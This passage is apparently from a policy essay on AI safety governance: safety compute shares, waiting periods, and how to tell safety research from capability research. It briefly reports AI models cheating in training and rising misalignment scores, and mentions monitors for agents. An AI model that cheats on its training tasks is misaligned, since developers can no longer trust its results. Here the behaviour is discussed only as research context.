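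A strict pairing rule based on the whole backlog might have kept Mythos-class models from the public indefinitely, because new reports kept arriving faster than patches. A better rule would use a fixed list of flaws. For example, it might require that maintainers had patched 95% of the confirmed serious flaws reported before 1 June in the 100 most widely used projects, and that most users had installed the patches. But Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, so a condition that bound only one company would give defenders time only until its rivals caught up.

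### A fixed share for safety

Proportional spending is much easier to write into a rule. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised a team working on the alignment of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received close to that share.

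Anthropic's safety work used 6% of the company's research computing power in July 2026, whereas the AI Futures Project suggests giving safety 25% of all computing power, including what serves customers. Under that plan, safety would get five sixths of the computing power used for research.

Reserving a fixed share of research computing power for safety does little to limit the pace of capability research. If Anthropic raised its safety share from 6% to a third, the computing power left for capability research would fall by about 29%. Growth of about 40% in its total research computing power would make up the loss, and frontier companies can grow that much in a year. The share also measures only how much computing power a company devotes to safety, so a company could meet the target and still have no protection against its next model.

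### Telling safety research from capability research

A spending share requires someone to decide which research counts as safety. So does any exemption for safety work, like the one in Anthropic's waiting period. This is difficult because the same research often advances both safety and capabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human ratings is the standard example of safety work that also improves capability. It can teach a model to refuse requests for malware, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes the model a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites it as a safety technique with such "capability externalities" and notes that safety advances can also make a system more suitable for deployment. A good monitor, for instance, lets a company trust an agent with longer jobs.

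Research on supervising stronger models, such as Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents, has the same problem. A method that lets a weak supervisor get good work out of a strong model could help people control AI they can't fully check. It could also help developers train AI on tasks that nobody can grade well, which are a major obstacle to further progress.

Safety benchmarks can also end up measuring general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of capability, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including scores on a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by making its model more capable. The pattern did not hold for other tests, and on one that measured hazardous knowledge, more capable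 models tended to be less safe. Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability.

Evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed, and whether safety and capability can be separated depends on which kind of safety one measures. If UK AISI is right that cheating depends more on training than on capability, progress against cheating would be easy to tell apart from progress in capability. But the misalignment scores in Kaplan's comparison improved as the base model got larger.

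The value of a waiting period depends on how much the exempt research advances capability. Suppose a company must wait 90 days before using a new model for capability research, and moves all its researchers to exempt safety projects in the meantime. If those projects advance capability half as fast as ordinary research does, the company makes 45 days' worth of ordinary progress during the wait. If they advance it a tenth as fast, the company makes nine days' worth.

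I think an exemption should cover work that does not change the model or its training methods, such as testing, monitoring, security and most interpretability research. New training methods should count as capability research unless outside evaluators find that they barely raise a model's general scores. This would delay some useful alignment work, but that work could still be done on older models. Requiring companies to publish their exempt research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would also discourage cheating. But if a safety method also makes models more capable, publishing it gives that gain to every rival, including foreign ones.

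Putting protection first mostly avoids the labelling problem. A regulator can test whether hospitals have patched their systems, or whether a filter stops requests for help with a pathogen, without deciding if the protection came from safety research or capability research.

Pairing is difficult because someone has to identify the hazard and test the countermeasure. This is feasible for software flaws and some biological risks. But defenders can't install the equivalent of a patch against a misaligned model beforehand, and the main protection is safety understanding. Nearly every increase in general capability could make such a model more dangerous, so a rule that required this protection first would apply to nearly every frontier model. For misalignment, strict pairing would therefore limit AI development in much the same way as pacing.
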